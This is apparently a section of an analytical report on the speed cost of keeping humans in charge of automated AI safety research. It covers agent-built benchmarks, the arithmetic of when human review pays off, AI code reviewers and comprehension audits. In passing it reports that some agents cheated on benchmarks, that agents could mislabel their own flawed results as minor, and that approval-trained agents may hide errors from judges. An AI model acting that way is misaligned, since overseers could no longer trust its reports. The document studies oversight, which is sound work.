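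Li, Jin and colleagues tested how much human direction helps when agents build benchmarks. Over ten rounds, an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks, reviewed other AI systems' attempts at them, read criticism from AI judges and revised the tasks. The aim was a valid benchmark that is hard for current systems. The agent chose everything itself in one condition, a person stated the goal in one sentence in another, and a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material in a third. The table gives three AI systems' scores on the finished benchmarks, where lower scores are better for the benchmark's builder. The two benchmarks built with human direction test whether an AI system can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

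| System taking the test | No direction | One sentence | Detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90 | 84 | 44 |
| Nemotron | 80 | 81 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 83 | 66 |

The effect was smaller on another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 91 there with one sentence of direction and 84 with detailed direction. On a third benchmark, about finding silent bugs in training code, progress had stalled after five rounds. The researchers then split the run in two and gave one half three instructions on how to build the tasks. Muse Spark's score fell to 64 in the half with instructions and to 88 in the other.

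These are single runs with ten tasks each. The agent without direction also chose its own subject, and detailed direction came with better material, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. But the pattern is the reverse of April's, when vague directions helped and detailed ones hurt. The difference is likely due to the quality of the feedback. An agent training a model against a good score soon finds out that an idea is bad, whoever proposed it. A low score on a new benchmark is harder to interpret, because the tasks may be hard, or they may be broken or impossible. Li, Jin and colleagues used AI judges to catch such defects, yet the agent still benefited from being told what to build and how. If this holds more widely, removing people from the design of tests would often lower quality, and the time saved wouldn't count as research speed lost by keeping humans in charge.

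### How much safety research has a score

Both Anthropic experiments needed "outcome-gradable" problems, as Wen and colleagues call them. A team of five agents can test about 150 methods in two days only if grading the results doesn't depend on a person. Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and wrote that "most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat as this one". On problems without such a measure, people may not notice an agent's errors, a risk that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines.

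frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, lists several kinds of safety work that can have a score. They include making models resist jailbreaks, training small models to behave better, and auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is much harder to score, because those models don't exist yet. People also still have to decide which scores are worth raising and make sense of surprising results.

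Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into experiments, conceptual research and direct work on particular AI systems. Conceptual research includes working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. But an agent may be able to run an experiment that can't be graded automatically. For example, it can measure how often a model lies under different conditions, but no automatic score shows whether those were the right conditions to test.

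Some failures are hard to score because they are rare or nobody has seen them yet. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each test slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment research will progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Like long training runs, slow tests would make human delays matter less.

Agents can also do poorly on tasks that can be scored. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks that involved finding concepts inside a model and using them to change what it writes. The agents came close to experts at telling a concept apart from similar ones, but they were far behind at changing the model's output and often misread their own measurements. If agents can't do tasks like these on their own, there may be no AI-only time to compare with the time taken under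 human direction.

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of safety research is gradable, and the answer has a large effect on the overall speed cost. Suppose a research program takes 100 days under human direction, with one task after another, and a company lets agents work alone on the gradable part only:

| Gradable share of the 100 days | Overall speed cost if it is 3 on gradable work | Overall speed cost if it is 10 on gradable work |
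|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 |

If only a fifth of the work is gradable, human direction of that part makes the program at most 1.25 times as long, however fast the agents are. Removing that direction could help the program more than this if researchers spent the time they saved on the other problems, as Wen and colleagues hope. They write that Anthropic has far more promising research directions than people to work on them, and that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

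No independent replication of either experiment appears to have been published. Li, Jin and colleagues included a version of the April problem among the 13 tasks they used to collect examples of cheating, but they were studying how well monitors detect cheating, not whether other agents could match the 0.97 result.

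## Time that human checking saves and wastes

A human check delays a project, but it can also prevent a longer delay. If an agent is about to train a model on mislabeled data, a person who looks at the data first can save days of useless training. A fair estimate of how much human checking slows research subtracts the time saved this way and adds the time people waste by sending agents in the wrong direction.

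### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L the hours the error would waste if nobody did. A check that takes c hours saves, on average,

p × d × L − c.

If work has a 5% chance of containing a problem that would waste 100 hours, a two-hour review that always catches the problem saves an average of 5 − 2 = 3 hours. The review will usually seem like a waste of time, because about 95 out of 100 such reviews find nothing and take two hours each. The other five save a net 98 hours each.

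Small changes to the example turn the saving into a loss:

| Change to the example | Rework prevented | Time for the check | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Only 1% of the work has a serious error | 1 hour | 2 hours | −1 hour |
| An error wastes 20 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | −1 hour |
| The reviewer catches 30% of errors | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | −0.5 hours |
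| The work waits 6 hours for the reviewer | 5 hours | 8 hours | −3 hours |

The reviewer has to catch at least 40% of the errors in the original case for checking to save as much time as it takes. False alarms raise that threshold. If the reviewer wrongly sends back one in 20 sound pieces of work, and each false alarm wastes 20 hours, the average saving drops from 3 hours to about 2.

Counting rework can show that human review speeds up a project. Suppose agents working alone could finish a project in 200 hours, but 20 of its steps each carry a 5% chance of an error that takes 100 hours to repair. Repairs would add 100 hours on average, for a total of 300. With a two-hour review at each of those steps that catches every error, the project would take 240 hours. Comparing only the first finishing dates gives a speed cost of 240/200, or 1.2, but the correct figure, which includes repairs, is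 240/300, or 0.8. If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, the reviewed project would take 310 hours on average and the speed cost would be 1.03.

Faster agents weaken the case for checking. If they can redo 100 hours of work in ten hours, the review prevents only half an hour of rework on average and still takes two hours. But some losses stay the same however fast the agents are, such as the month another team spends building on a false result.

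Nobody seems to have measured p, d and L together for safety research, so these calculations show what matters but not how real reviews turn out.

### Problems that people judge badly

Reviewers may be least likely to catch the most important errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated safety research is riskiest on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where there is no clear standard of success and human judgment is systematically flawed. Training agents on human approval won't fix this, because approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

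The paper focuses mainly on the final safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model secretly pursues goals of its own. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the substitutes show about the real model and combine many results that may share the same weakness.

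Even flawless studies can together support a wrong conclusion. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. That chance rises to about 20% if they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. A reviewer could read each study carefully and still not notice that they share the assumption.

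People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training that rewards agents for pleasing human judges tends to leave the errors that judges miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that shows the model it is being tested. They produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. In many fields later research exposes such errors, but in safety research the first sign could be that a model already in use is misaligned.

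The paper supports this with an argument rather than an experiment, and it accepts that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. It also doesn't consider deliberate sabotage, so its conclusion doesn't depend on agents trying to deceive anyone.

This argument both supports and weakens the case for human direction, because checking matters most where people do it worst, where an error wastes many hours (L is large) and reviewers are unlikely to catch it (d is small). Suppose 5% of code has an error that wastes 20 hours. A code review that catches 90% of these errors saves 0.9 hours on average. A review of whether an experiment supports its conclusion might catch only 10% of errors, but if 20% of such conclusions are wrong and each wastes 1,000 hours, the review saves 20 hours on average.

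A bad review can waste more time than it took if it makes people stop looking for errors. When a team treats approval as proof, an error that someone would have found the next week may last for months. The harm from releasing a dangerous model can't be measured in hours.

Scoring results with a benchmark avoids some of this problem, but a few of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested still cheated, and a high-scoring method from the April experiment failed on a production model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that, in general, reading finished outputs won't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. That would take more human time than a review at the end.

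### When the researcher takes a wrong turn

People also waste time by choosing the wrong next step. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher's choice sent the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models, shown only the work up to that point, proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

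The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance alone could move the 64% figure by about eight percentage points either way.

Anthropic says it chose the moments behind the 64% because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the figure doesn't show that the model usually makes better decisions than researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were like these strong moves, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion in about 24% of all decisions. More than two-thirds of decisions would have to be detours for the judge to prefer the model's suggestion most of the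 time.

Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased toward AI. The result shows that the judge didn't always favor the model, but hindsight may still have swayed it, because it had access to the outcomes. The researcher's step had led nowhere in the first set, which could make almost any alternative look good, whereas it had worked in the second. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so they might have led to detours too. A fairer test would be to pick moments at random, try both the researcher's step and the model's, and time how long each took to reach a result.

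Still, the test shows that human direction slows research by more than the time agents spend waiting. If a researcher spends five hours on a detour that an agent would have avoided, those hours count toward the slowdown even if the agents were busy throughout.

Handing every decision to a model could easily lose more time than it saves. If one of a researcher's ten decisions leads to a five-hour detour, the 64% figure implies that a model would save 3.2 hours on that decision, on average. But if the model chose worse than the researcher in 80% of the other nine, and each worse choice wasted half an hour, it would lose 3.6 hours. Asking the model for a second opinion takes only minutes and keeps the researcher in charge. But it helps only if the researcher can tell when the model is right, which may be hard for someone who has just failed to notice the detour.

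### Letting AI review first

An AI system can save human time by reading the work first. A person still decides which warnings to act on and whether to accept the change. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on earlier changes and found that it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

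Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and tests, so catching a third of them is a substantial gain. The share of all bugs that the reviewer would catch could be higher or lower. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised or how many bugs it missed that people had caught.

Several layers of review can all miss the same bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26 change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed multiple human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause, which they fixed on April 10. Anthropic later gave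 its review tool all the relevant code, and the tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on what human reviewers add. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half. AI agents then reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained bugs. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings for 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

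Across both groups, the agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, and the agent and human reviewers together caught 82.1%. So the people added about ten percentage points. Applying this to the earlier example gives a rough idea of what their time is worth after an automated review:

| Review | Share of errors it adds | Rework prevented | Time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 2.5 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
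| Agent alone | 72% | 3.6 hours | 10 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Person after the agent | 10% | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | −1.5 hours |

On these numbers, a full human review after the agent's review wastes time. But people caught exactly half the bugs only because Yang and colleagues built the benchmark that way, and the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found. It also doesn't measure false alarms. The best agent listed about six findings per change, so a person who spends five minutes on each spends half an hour per change.

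The benchmark helps show where people should spend their time. Agents did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines alone. They scored up to 25.5% lower on code from two large private projects, where reviewers more often needed to know the project. People were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs. Safety experiments probably resemble the harder cases, since a flaw may lie in what the test measures rather than in the code.

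Automated review doesn't necessarily save reviewers time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experts who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and didn't finish sooner. AI reviewers have improved since then, and the best score on the benchmark rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. If people approve whatever the AI passes, their review adds delay without catching anything, and the company might as well skip it and admit that AI makes the decision.

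### Reviewing by stakes

A company can also save the full human review for the results that matter most. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three levels of review for AI-run science. Automated checks cover routine matters such as formats and basic statistics, people inspect random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims get a full review. Agents could explore freely, and people would review their work more closely before anyone asserts a result. People would still decide which claims to believe and what counts as high stakes.

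Reviewing only the important results can save a lot of time. Consider 100 results, each with a 5% chance of a serious error that a two-hour review would catch. Ten of the results are important, and an error in one of them would waste 100 hours of work. An error in any of the other 90 would waste 5 hours. Reviewing everything takes 200 hours and prevents an average of 72.5 hours of rework, while reviewing only the ten important results takes 20 hours and prevents an average of 50.

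Checking minor results less closely depends on someone sorting the results correctly. A small experiment may look harmless until ten others build on it. If agents do the sorting, they can also label their own flawed results as minor, so those results get less checking. Checking a random sample of the results labeled minor would show how often that happens, although it would probably miss rare errors.

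The evidence for review by stakes is mostly indirect. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests make reviews worse. Asking people for fewer approvals could therefore raise d as well as lower c. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

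Even reviewers who mean to be careful have reasons to skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that shallow review is rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a study that put the rate of shallow code reviews at 14%.

Planting known errors is a direct way to find out whether reviews have become a formality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule the agent. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of d is 30%, which is too low for the two-hour review to save time. Twenty is a small sample, so the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%. The test probably also overestimates d, because people plant the kinds of errors they already know about. The paper also recommends limiting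 each reviewer's load, and slowing or pausing agents when work exceeds that limit. This keeps the review meaningful but causes a visible delay.

Clearer reports could make each review shorter. In the August experiment, every agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results. An AI monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper, so that people could later understand the method without rerunning it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Another agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. Nobody has shown that this works, and people who read only the new studies would depend heavily on the agents that chose what to keep.

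### Testing whether people understand the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing the people responsible for research instead of the work itself. Independent auditors would select finished pieces of research and question the staff at short notice, without help from AI, in a meeting of about 90 minutes. Staff must know how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They should also be familiar with the findings and the analysis, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

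The auditors then pass the work, pass it conditionally or fail it. If they fail it, the company can't release anything that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. People still direct the research and accept its results, and most projects never stop for an audit.

Sampling keeps the number of audits small. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

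1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. One failure is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't identify the other work that nobody understands.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or around 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the time to set up access. Preparing for the audits would take more time than the audits themselves, because staff would have to understand their agents' work well enough to pass. If they needed five more hours for each of 500 pieces of work in a quarter, that would add 2,500 hours. They would recover some of that time by finding mistakes, but nobody knows how much.

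No company has tried the audits yet. The case for them rests on evidence that review has become thinner. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found that by June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Regular contributors' code output had meanwhile risen by a median of 183%. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line don't prove that people understand less, since AI code can be wordy and some discussion may have moved elsewhere.

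Companies already publish some related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the published measures shows whether staff understand the work.

The audits could become a formality too. Teams might rehearse answers, and auditors who depend on a company's goodwill might hesitate to fail anyone. If a pilot found no gaps, that could mean the staff understood everything or that the auditors asked the wrong questions. Errors of scientific judgment also don't count as failures of understanding under the grading rules, so a team could explain every detail of a safety test, pass the audit, and still be wrong about what the test shows.
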